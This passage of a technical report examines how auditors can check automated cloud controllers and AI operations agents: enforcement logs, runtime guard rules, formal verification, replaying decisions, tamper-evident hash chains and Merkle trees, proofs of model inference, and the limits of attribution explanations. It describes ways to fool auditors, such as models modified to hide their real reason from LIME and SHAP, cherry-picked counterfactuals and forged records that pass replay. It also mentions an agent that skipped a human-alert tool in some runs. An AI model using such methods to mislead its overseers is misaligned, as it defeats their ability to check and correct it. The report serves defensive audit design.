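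The log may still have gaps. Open Policy Agent discards the stored answers if they make an entry too large, and it drops whole entries when they exceed a rate limit the company has set. Companies can also hide sensitive fields, and the entry then lists what is missing. They can filter out entire decisions too, and one sample filter in the manual drops every request that a certain rule allowed. This saves space, but an auditor who finds no entry for an action can't tell whether the rule allowed it or nobody checked it.

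An entry also proves only what decision Open Policy Agent returned. Another program requests the decision and has to enforce it, so the auditor should compare the entry with a log of what happened next. Kubernetes avoids this problem by checking the rule in the same component that accepts the command, but its audit setting records only failed checks. To record a pass, the author of the rule has to add an annotation, such as the number of replicas requested, which Kubernetes copies into its audit log.

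### Permissions, limits and goals

Written policies can affect a controller in three ways. A permission determines whether an action is allowed at all, such as an agent issuing refunds. A limit changes the action, as when the shop's removal limit changed 12 replicas to 15. A goal sets out what the company wants to achieve, such as an SLO that 95% of requests get an answer within 50 milliseconds, but doesn't specify what the controller should do at any given moment.

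Permissions are the easiest to trace, because the verdict is yes or no and the action stays as the controller proposed it. When a limit changes an action, the log has to contain both the original and the altered version, or an auditor might think the controller itself chose 15 replicas. Refusing a request can also have a very different result from altering it. If the shop's enforcement point had refused the request for 12 replicas, the shop would have kept all 20. Kubernetes now supports both kinds of rule. Rules that alter a command became a stable feature in version 1.36, according to Kubernetes' *Mutating Admission Policy*.

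Goals are the hardest to trace. No enforcement point can test the removal of five replicas against "95% within 50 milliseconds", because the result isn't known until later. With a reinforcement-learning controller, designers usually build the goal into the reward instead, for example as

reward = −(cost of replicas) − w × (percentage of slow requests).

The written goal doesn't determine w. Suppose that removing five replicas saves 5 units and raises the share of slow requests from 3% to 7%. If w is 1, the penalty is 4 units, so the controller removes the replicas and breaks the SLO. If w is 2, the penalty is 8 units, so it keeps them. Both values are attempts to express the same SLO. The formula also leaves out the SLO's 5% limit on slow requests, so a rise from 3% to 7%, which breaks the target, carries the same penalty as a rise from 10% to 14%.

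After training, an auditor can't find either the SLO or w in the controller's weights. Published rewards contain numbers like w. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, score Sage, a learned controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over a network, by

0.60 × delivery rate + 0.25 × delay score − 0.15 × loss,

with each measurement on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that trained a controller on this reward would have decided that delivery rate counts 2.4 times as much as delay. Somebody should own and approve that decision in the same way as the shop's minimum of 10, and record which version of the weights produced which version of the controller.

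### Rules that step in at risky moments

A controller can stay within every limit and still perform badly. Runtime protection adds rules that detect situations where a particular controller tends to fail, and correct its action only in those situations. Hè and colleagues built ReGuard, a system of this kind, and tested it on three reinforcement-learning controllers: Sage, the video controller Pensieve, and Park, which assigns incoming jobs to servers.

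ReGuard starts by looking for trouble. A search program proposes a sequence of network conditions, within bounds that operators consider realistic. ReGuard runs the controller under those conditions, runs several reference methods (mostly established hand-written algorithms) under the same ones, and calculates

regret = reward of the best reference method − reward of the controller.

An outage that defeats every method produces little regret, so the search concentrates on failures the controller could have avoided. In one case, a fast connection occasionally lost a little data, and Sage slowed down so much that it sent 94% less than BBR, a hand-written algorithm. The search found conditions in which the three controllers lost 43–64% of the achievable performance. Sage's average gap was 63.8% in these conditions and 1.7% in normal ones.

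ReGuard then compares the controller's decisions with those of the successful method and labels each situation: back off, push harder or leave the action alone. From these labels it learns short rules with thresholds. One of the rules for Park flags a job as risky if four conditions hold:

- the job is small
- the load is uneven across servers
- a certain slow server has more work than the least busy one
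- a certain fast server would still be lightly loaded after taking the job

Each threshold comes from the controller's measurements in normal conditions. "Small", for instance, means in the smallest quarter of jobs.

The rule describes a fault people can understand. In one test, Park sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. When a job is risky, further rules make suitable fast servers available, and Park chooses among the allowed servers. For Sage, ReGuard moves the sending rate up or down by a fixed step. If no rule applies, the controller's action is left unchanged.

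One round of this closed 79–85% of the gaps without retraining. Hè and colleagues then searched for new failures in the protected controllers and learned the rules again. After three rounds, the average gap that the search could find for Sage had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%. For Park, it had fallen to 2.4% from either 43.5% or 33.5% (the paper gives both figures). The protected controllers also did slightly better in normal conditions, where retraining often made controllers worse. The checks are quick enough for Sage, which has 10 milliseconds for each decision and used about half of that with the rules, compared with 41% without them.

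This is good evidence, though not a guarantee, that a few readable rules can repair much of what is wrong with an unreadable controller. The tests used emulated and simulated networks and did not include an autoscaler. Hè and colleagues prove that the worst case is at least as bad as what the search finds and, under certain assumptions, not much worse. How much worse depends on how good the search and the reference methods are.

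ReGuard's rules are also not yet written policy in the sense an auditor needs. Software derived them from data, and nobody at a company decided that the smallest quarter of jobs should get special treatment. A company could adopt the rules by giving them an owner, tests and version numbers. But ReGuard relearns the whole set in each round, so a rule the company approved last month may be different or gone, and the company would have to approve the set again.

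### Proving compliance in advance

An enforcement point checks actions one at a time, as they arrive. Formal verification instead tries to prove that a controller will follow a rule for every input in a given range. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) describe a system that does this during and after training. They later renamed both the system and the paper *Canopy*, but the results below are from the 2024 version.

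Canopy works with Orca, a learned controller that adjusts how much data a computer may have in transit at once. An older algorithm proposes an amount, and Orca's neural network multiplies it by a factor between a quarter and four. People wrote the rule, which has two parts. The controller must not increase the amount if recent delays have been in the top quarter of their scale, or decrease it if they have been in the bottom quarter.

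To prove the first part, Canopy feeds the neural network a range of delays, 0.75 to 1, instead of a single number. It calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output. Suppose the controller were just

change = 3 − 5 × delay.

For delays from 0.75 to 1, the change is between −2 and −0.75. The change is always negative, so the controller can't increase the amount at any of these delays, including ones nobody has tested.

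For a neural network, the calculated range is usually wider than the true one. For example, delay − delay is always 0, but if delay can vary by 0.25, a method that treats the two delays as separate ranges gets −0.25 to 0.25 and can't rule out an increase. Canopy's proofs are therefore reliable, but a missing proof doesn't show that the controller would break the rule. Splitting the input range into smaller slices makes the result more exact but takes longer.

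A plain pass or fail would give the controller little to learn from during training, so Canopy calculates the share of the output range that complies. If the change could be anything from −3 to 1 and must not be above 0, the score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The reward for training is then

(1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × compliance score,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much compliance counts.

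Yang and colleagues tested Canopy on 22 recorded or invented patterns of network capacity, checking each decision with 50 slices. With λ at 0.25, they could prove full compliance on 50–66% of time steps for the high-delay part of the rule and 62–71% for the low-delay part, 1.8 to 6.5 times as often as for the original Orca. Canopy also shortened the longest 5% of delays, by 7–38% on connections with little room for queues and by 29–78% on those with a lot. But it used 7.5% less of the available capacity in one group of tests, and training ran at about a fifth of the speed.

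A second rule required that a 5% error in the measured delay change the controller's output by no more than 1%. Yang and colleagues could prove that the rule held on 44–70% of steps for Canopy, a controller trained on it, and on fewer than 5% for Orca. When they added such errors, Orca's use of the connection fell by up to 18%, and Canopy's by at most 2%.

These are large improvements, but between a third and a half of decisions on high delays still had no complete proof. Canopy also varies only the delay and keeps the other measurements at the values observed at that moment, so a proof for one moment may not hold in other situations the controller might meet.

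Canopy also can't handle rules about sequences of actions, because it would need a model of how the network responds to each action. The method might prove that an autoscaler never requests fewer than 10 replicas, because that rule concerns a single action. The removal limit would be harder to prove because it covers ten minutes of actions, unless the controller's inputs included recent removals. An enforcement point with a record of recent removals can check both rules with simple arithmetic, so a company may gain little from proving limits of this kind.

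Verification is more useful for rules about how a controller should respond to its measurements, since those rules are closer to goals. Canopy's results also show that goals are hard to trace. During Orca's ordinary training, its reward rose while its compliance with the rule fell, so a controller can earn more reward while getting worse at something its designers wanted. The choice of λ matters too. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 cut delays by 32% and capacity use by 8.2%, and raising it to 0.75 cut them by 42% and 10.1%. Yang and colleagues learned this by training a controller with each value, and could not have worked it out from the rule or the formula.

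People also have to know what to verify. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* that writing such rules by hand is slow and error-prone, and that experts tend to cover only extreme cases. Experts can easily say that a video controller should not choose the lowest quality on an excellent connection, but it is much harder to say which choice is wrong on an average one. Their software instead records what older, trusted algorithms do in similar situations and derives a rule that allows any choice at least one of them made.

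Rules derived in this way cover more situations, and people can read them. But Chaudhary and colleagues treat them as guidance rather than strict requirements, because a learned controller is supposed to do better than the older algorithms and will sometimes have to depart from them. An auditor who found such a departure would have a reason to ask about it, but could call it a breach of policy only if the company had adopted the rule.

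## Whether a recorded decision can be replayed and the record trusted

All four approaches depend on records. An auditor can test a record by replaying the decision, which means running the same controller version on the recorded inputs and checking whether it gives the recorded decision. If version 41 of the shop's forecaster now returns 1,500 requests a second instead of the recorded 1,200, either the record is wrong or the auditor did not reproduce the original conditions.

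### What has to stay the same

To replay the forecast, the auditor needs:

- the measurements as the forecaster received them, including any gaps
- the weights of version 41
- the code that prepared the measurements and ran the model, including its software libraries
- the configuration, such as 100 requests a second per replica
- the random seed, a number that determines a program's sequence of random choices, if it makes any
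- hardware that does arithmetic in the same way, or software that imitates it

Some inputs are easy to overlook. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared language models' outputs on different processors. One model's standard template inserted the current date into every prompt, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different text. This changed the output for up to 37.6% of prompts in comparisons that would otherwise have matched completely.

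A controller that keeps learning is harder to replay because the weights behind a decision may have existed for only 15 seconds. The company can store a copy of the controller's state at each decision, including the weights and anything else that affects its next action or update. If the state takes up 10 megabytes and changes every 15 seconds, the company would store 5,760 copies a day, or about 58 gigabytes. It could instead save one copy an hour, along with every measurement, reward and random seed since, and let the auditor rerun up to 240 updates. But a small arithmetic difference in an early update would carry over into all the later ones. Updating the controller only once a day would require just one copy a day, but the controller would perform somewhat worse. The autoscaler that Khilji and colleagues retested did about three times worse when they stopped its learning altogether.

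### Same request, different answer

Computers usually round after every addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Most such differences are tiny, but near a threshold they can change the decision. The shop's rule rounds up, so a forecast of 1,200 gives 12 replicas and one of 1,200.0001 gives 13. If a replay gives a different number of replicas, an auditor should therefore check whether the forecasts match within a small tolerance before drawing any conclusion.

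Language models are more sensitive because they generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects all the later ones. Engineers can set a model to choose the most likely token every time, but this doesn't guarantee the same output. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its processors add numbers. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the customer can't record.

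Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers fixed the order in which the model's computations added numbers, all 1,000 answers were the same.

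The type of processor can also change a model's output. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU). Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of processors. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-term sum whose correct value is 0.002. One NVIDIA processor returns 0.0020 and another returns 0.

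*Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that the provider of a hosted model may also update the model or replace low-level software without telling anyone. A mismatch when replaying a hosted agent is therefore only weak evidence that the record is wrong, though a replay that reproduces a long answer exactly is strong evidence that it is right.

### What exact replay costs

The usual remedy is to make the processor add numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling, which slows it down because it can't choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42, or about 60%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

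Making some answers repeatable can also slow responses for customers who don't need repeatability. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, the whole group slowed to about 415 tokens a second. The paper's alternative generates tokens the fast way, then recomputes them in small groups under fixed conditions. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of requests never had to go back. Only requests that need to be repeatable require the extra computation, so a company could reserve it for those that might lead an operations agent to change something.

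*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy requests. The system handled 15–324% more work than the usual remedy, but it suits busy servers, because a request that arrives alone must be processed with dummy requests in all the other places. The guarantee also covers only the same hardware and software, which the company may have replaced by the time an auditor arrives.

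Cooper and colleagues address that problem by making every type of processor add numbers in the same order in the largest part of the calculation. Differences then remained in only one of 12 combinations of model and test, where they affected 0.08% of problems. Badash and colleagues instead imitate the GPU on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's work, and their software matched the GPU's result in every multiplication they tested, provided they knew which GPU had run it. The decision record should therefore name the processor type.

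An auditor who can't get an exact match could feed the recorded text back into the model and check that each token ranked at or near the top of the model's predictions. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, the top-ranked token was typically only about 13% more likely than the second at the point where ordinary outputs first diverged, so a recorded token with a very low probability would be suspicious. This test is weaker than an exact match because, as Badash and colleagues warn, a dishonest provider could hide harmful changes within whatever tolerance the auditor allows.

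### Replaying an agent

An operations agent also acts on what its tools return. If the agent restarted a server because memory use was at 94%, the auditor can't get that reading from the live system afterwards. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) therefore distinguishes a live rerun from a controlled replay, in which the tester supplies stored tool results. Even in a controlled replay, the tester has no stored result to supply if the agent makes a tool call it didn't make the first time.

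Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, using tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tools and 0.69 for the inputs the agents gave them. The final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time. These measurements suggest a more moderate problem than the one Mostafavi (2026) warns of in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, where identical situations can lead agents to radically different sequences of tool calls.

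Yagubyan found that differences in the details did not predict failure, perhaps because many were as trivial as "Alice" versus "alice". In an autoscaling command, though, the details include the number of replicas, so a difference may not be trivial.

Khatchadourian's results show why an auditor has to decide what to compare between runs. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data faults three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. In one case it chose to quarantine the data every time but called the tool that alerts a human only once, which an auditor would have missed by comparing only the decisions.

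The number of replays also matters. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three replays will all agree 73% of the time, and eight only 43%. Both studies used older models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

A successful replay shows that this controller gives this output for these inputs. If version 41 returns 1,200 again, the auditor still doesn't know why, and if the actual load was 1,900, the replay repeats the forecasting error. Replay also can't detect careful forgery. Someone who altered the recorded load could run version 41 on the new figures and record that forecast, and the replay would match. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the record is original.

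### Hash chains

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length, and the same data always gives the same value. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two different pieces of data with the same value. A hash chain links log entries by including each entry's hash in the data hashed for the next entry.

As a simple example, a toy hash multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The entries below are the shop's replica counts at four moments, and the chain starts from 0. Somebody later changes the second count from 15 to 18 to make the removal look smaller.

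| Entry | Original count | Original hash | Altered count | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 58 | 18 | 61 |
| 3 | 15 | 33 | 15 | 54 |
| 4 | 19 | 56 | 19 | 9 |

The change alters every later hash, so an auditor who received the final hash of 56 on the day would detect it. Deleting an entry or swapping two different ones would also change the final hash. With this toy hash, a forger could restore the final hash to 56 by changing the third count to 91, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent with SHA-256.

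The chain does not help if the forger can also replace the auditor's copy of the final hash. The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to somebody outside its control. Entries made since it last sent a hash remain unprotected.

### Merkle trees

To check one old entry in a chain, the auditor needs every entry after it. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes this much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries A, B, C and D, with H as the hash function:

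a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)

left = H(a, b), right = H(c, d)

root = H(left, right)

Suppose the auditor has the root and asks for entry B. The company supplies B, a and right. The auditor calculates b from B, then left from a and b, then the root from left and right. If the result equals the stored root, B was in the log, and the auditor has not had to see the other entries. (Short entries need a random number added before hashing, or the auditor could find A by trying likely values.)

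With a million entries, the company would have to supply only 20 hashes. A thousand autoscalers that each log one decision every 15 seconds would write 5.76 million entries a day, and the company would have to supply 23 hashes.

An auditor can also use the tree to check that nobody has changed earlier entries. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log contained only A and B. That root is `left`. After C and D are added, the company supplies `right`, and the auditor checks that `H(left, right)` equals the new root. If it does, A and B are unchanged.

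Neither structure can detect an entry that was false from the start. Khatchadourian's logs recorded a temperature of zero, the setting that removes random choice, for requests that had never set a temperature. A hash chain would have preserved this mistake. Neither structure can reveal an action that the controller never logged, either. Missing entries are easier to detect when decisions follow a regular timetable. For example, an autoscaler that decides every 15 seconds should produce 240 entries an hour. An operations agent has no such timetable, so the auditor would have to compare its trace with another log, such as the Kubernetes audit log.

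### Tamper-evident logs in use

AWS already offers a hash chain for CloudTrail, its log of commands to Amazon's services. With validation switched on, CloudTrail produces a signed file every hour that contains a SHA-256 hash of each log file from that hour and the hash of the previous hourly file. It produces this file even if there was no activity, so the customer can distinguish a quiet hour from a deleted log. AWS holds the signing key, so the chain protects against tampering by the customer's staff or an intruder, but not by AWS. The chain covers only commands, so the shop would have to build its own for its decision records.

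Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs, based on Merkle trees, that record the certificates browsers use to confirm they have reached the right website. Engineers at Google designed it after attackers obtained false certificates for Google's sites from DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, in 2011. Major browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never ordered.

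Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, addresses two weaknesses of a tamper-evident log: entries can be missing or false. An unlogged certificate is nearly useless, and a website's owner can recognise a false one. A cloud company could discourage missing entries in a similar way by making the enforcement point refuse any action without a receipt from the log. False entries are harder to catch, because nobody outside the company knows what its forecaster returned. A dishonest log operator could also show different hash trees to different people, so observers need to compare root hashes.

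### Proving that a secret rule was followed

An auditor can't replay a controller that its owner refuses to disclose. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing a program's code is neither sufficient nor always necessary for holding its owner to account. Readers may not be able to tell what the code will do or whether it is the code that ran, and publication can expose trade secrets or help people game the rule. Even without publishing the code, the owner should at least be able to show "procedural regularity", meaning that it fixed the rule in advance and applied the same rule to everybody.

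The owner first publishes a commitment to the rule, for example a hash of the rule combined with a long random number. The commitment reveals nothing about the rule but prevents the owner from changing it later. For each decision, the owner also commits to the inputs and the result, and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule gives this result on these inputs. Anyone can check the proof without learning the rule or the inputs. A court or regulator can still demand to see the rule and compare it with the commitment. If the rule involves chance, the owner must not be able to choose the random seed.

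A provider that rents out a forecaster but keeps the model secret could use this method to prove that it ran version 41 and not a cheaper substitute. But the proof would be valid even if the load figures were false or the rule were bad. Kroll and colleagues accept that somebody still has to judge the rule itself, and that engineers have to design a system for such proofs from the start.

### Proofs of a model's calculation

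Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work for neural networks. The owner first rewrites the calculation as conditions on whole numbers. For the shop's rounding rule, 12 is correct if the forecast is greater than 100 × 11 and no more than 100 × 12. A neural network produces a very large number of conditions, most of them about long sums. A method called sumcheck lets the checker test a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so about a million terms take 20 rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the owner replies with a short formula, so a false total is extremely unlikely to pass the test.

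These proofs used to be very slow. An earlier system, zkLLM, took about 13 minutes to prove how a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, according to Xia and colleagues. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Generating the proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

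Solberg's system produces proofs for a whole-number version of the model, in which rounding can't vary between machines. This version's most likely token matches the original's 86.3% of the time, so a company would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers for the proofs to apply to the outputs they receive. The proofs also leak information about the weights, so they are suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

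Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model that has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token, and each proof is about 19 megabytes. But by default, each proof checks only the token that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens, and FlashProve doesn't check random choices between tokens.

An auditor who is allowed to see the model's weights can repeat the calculation, and so has little use for such proofs. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a proof for one block of a language model took 40.9 seconds to produce and 0.18 seconds to check, while repeating the calculation took 0.09 seconds.

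A faster method combines commitments with spot checks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to the intermediate values of a model's calculation by putting them in a Merkle tree. This takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with seven billion weights, while a full zkLLM proof for the same model took 388 seconds. For the spot check, the owner reveals only the values along a path through the network, so the check covers only part of the calculation and could miss a small deviation. But a company could make the commitment at every decision and reveal values only when an auditor asks.

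*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold proofs of model execution, and judged the extra computing to be orders of magnitude too expensive for the largest models. Two months later, Solberg reported a cost of 6.4 cents a request, which makes cost a weaker objection, at least for mid-sized models with public weights.

A load forecaster is a much easier case. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an early system that proved the output of an image classifier with 15 million weights in 88.3 seconds. Amazon updates its load forecasts only every six hours, which would leave plenty of time for such a proof. Even an autoscaler that decides every 15 seconds could act at once and prove the decision later, as long as it commits to its inputs and weights when it acts.

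## Whether explanations match the model and help the people who read them

Replay can't explain the shop's forecast of 1,200 requests a second. The Shapley scores offered an explanation, in which recent traffic lowered the forecast by 200 and the calendar lowered it by 100. Suppose the company has a second forecaster that uses the same two inputs and also predicts 1,200.

| Inputs the forecaster has | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
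|---|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Recent traffic only | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| Calendar only | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Both | 1,200 | 1,200 |

In the second forecaster, recent traffic changes the forecast by −100 if the method adds it first and by −300 if it adds it after the calendar, so its score is −200. The calendar changes the forecast by 0 if added first and by −200 if added second, so its score is −100. These scores are the same as the first forecaster's, although the first subtracts a fixed amount for each input and in the second the calendar changes the forecast only in combination with recent traffic.

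The two forecasters differ in what they would have predicted without the calendar. The first would have predicted 1,300, and the controller would have requested 13 replicas. The second would have predicted 1,400, and the controller would have requested 14. An auditor who read the calendar's score of −100 as the difference the calendar made to the prediction would be right about the first forecaster and wrong about the second.

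### A limit on what the scores can show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves a general result of this kind for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the usual software for Shapley scores, have both properties.

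The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the output responds when one input moves within a range around its actual value. For example, would the forecast rise or fall if the load were slightly higher? The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously and that the baseline includes some values outside the range. It also assumes that the model is of a flexible kind, which could behave one way inside the range and quite differently outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. If the user has to decide between two possible behaviours from the scores alone, then

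chance of recognising the first behaviour ≤ 1 − chance of recognising the second,

where each chance is for the least favourable model with that behaviour. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit, so the scores guarantee nothing better than a guess.

For example, suppose a forecaster's only input is the current load, which is 1,480, and the baseline is a load of 1,700. Completeness requires the score to equal the forecast at 1,480 minus the forecast at 1,700. If those forecasts are 1,200 and 1,500, the score is −300. It would be −300 whether the forecast rises or falls between loads of 1,450 and 1,510.

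The theorem covers changes to an input's value, not its removal, so the two forecasters illustrate the problem but are not strictly an example of it. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the actual case, including LIME, did much better on some of the table datasets but failed in many other tests.

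All these methods give correct answers for a linear model, such as a forecaster that multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results. But an auditor could read the coefficients of such a forecaster directly.

For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with random changes to the input. If one change has a 1% chance of revealing that an input matters, 230 such changes have a 90% chance. Their example, with ten inputs, needs about 20,000 runs. That would take a lot of computing time for a large language model but probably not for a load forecaster.

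### Methods that disagree with each other

An auditor who tries several explanation methods on one decision may get different explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had seen methods disagree.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. The methods disagreed less on models with few inputs, which is encouraging for explaining autoscalers, but ten of the 15 pairs still sometimes ranked the seven inputs of the COMPAS data on repeat offending in roughly opposite orders.

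They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another group of 24 or 25 people (the paper gives both numbers) and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these conflicts are not real disagreements, because the methods calculate different things. For example, the shop's scores must add up to −300 with a baseline of 1,500, but to +100 with a baseline of 1,100. The paper proposes checking that two methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, use the same baseline, and fill in missing inputs in the same way. If each method's approximation error is also small, any remaining difference is a real disagreement. An auditor can make these checks only if the company has stored the baseline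 and the method's settings along with the scores.

Filling in missing inputs is difficult when the inputs are related. For example, falling traffic and a quiet time of day tend to occur together, but only some methods account for this when they fill in one of them. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that methods that do and methods that don't can produce different scores even if the inputs do not interact in the model.

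Scores can also differ between models that make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found this across 24 datasets. Models of the same type mostly had similar scores, but models of different types, such as tree-based and linear models, often did not. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so the difference isn't necessarily a fault in the explanations. An auditor should therefore not use scores from a distilled tree, or from the forecaster that has since replaced version 41, to explain what version 41 did.

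### Explanations that hide the real reason

A company could also mislead an auditor on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that made decisions about crime and credit using only race or gender, then modified them so that explanations would point to a harmless input. In the simplest version, LIME ranked a harmless input first instead of race or gender in 91–100% of cases, depending on the dataset, and SHAP did so in 84–100%. SHAP was harder to fool when they used two harmless inputs, but it still failed to rank race or gender first in 67% and 71% of cases on the two datasets they tried.

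The models modified to fool LIME made the same decisions as the originals in every test case. Those modified to fool SHAP matched the originals in only 75–91% of cases, so keeping the reason out of SHAP's explanations also changed some decisions.

This is an old result, but *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) still calls the attack state of the art. A review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), concludes that audits based on post-hoc explanations can be useful in practice but are limited in what they can guarantee. According to the review, a company can disguise an unfair model even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations and never inspects the model.

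A company can also mislead an auditor by choosing which true explanations to give. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision, and a decision usually has several. The shop's controller might have kept more replicas if the load had not fallen, or if the calendar had shown a sale. If somebody forgot to enter the sale, the company might prefer to mention only the load. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that someone who has several valid counterfactuals can often choose one that leaves out an awkward input.

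The published attacks are about fairness to people, and an autoscaler's owner has less to hide. But a provider that rents out a forecaster might have a similar motive to hide something after an expensive outage, particularly if the provider also writes the explanation.

### Saliency maps of game-playing programs

Researchers have tested explanations of reinforcement-learning controllers mostly on video games. A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the program's choice, much as attribution scores show which measurements most influence a cloud controller's choice.

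*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about the behaviour of such programs from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind by changing the game. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own figure, which suggested that the program used the score to find its way. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or resetting it at random. The program played worse, by varying amounts, but the maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in results and the change in highlighting was only 0.041 to 0.274. The score affected the program, but the maps didn't show how or how much.

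A well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, is that programs learn to aim through a gap in the wall. Saliency maps highlighted the gap, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, and the gap with them, the highlighting did not simply follow. They concluded that such maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them.

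Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) write in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that nobody can check an explanation of a large neural network against its true mechanism, because that mechanism is still unknown. They therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a program that works with modern attribution methods and whose every step people can inspect. The program matches a reference version exactly on all 64 supported games. Researchers can now use it to compare explanations with a known mechanism, though the paper does not yet grade any methods this way.

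### Rare overloads and forecast errors

A distilled copy can have high average fidelity and still be wrong on the few decisions that change anything, or during rare overloads. A controller that decides every 15 seconds makes 172,800 decisions in 30 days. Suppose the shop had one 20-minute overload in that time, covering 80 decisions. A decision tree that differed from the controller on all 80 and matched it on the rest would have a fidelity of 99.95%, but it would be useless for explaining the overload, which is probably the only thing the auditor wants to understand.

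The auditor should therefore ask for a separate figure for fidelity during overloads, which would be zero in this example. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* describes a similar fairness check that compares a copy's fidelity across groups of people. A large gap can be a sign of manipulation, although any imperfect copy will have some gap. If the shop has had few overloads, engineers could run the controller and the copy on simulated ones. They could also search for the conditions in which the two disagree most, as Hè and colleagues searched for conditions in which a controller fails.

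Even a perfect explanation of the forecast would not explain why the forecast was wrong. The shop's Shapley scores do not depend on the actual load of 1,900, so they would be the same if the load had been 1,200 and the forecast exactly right.

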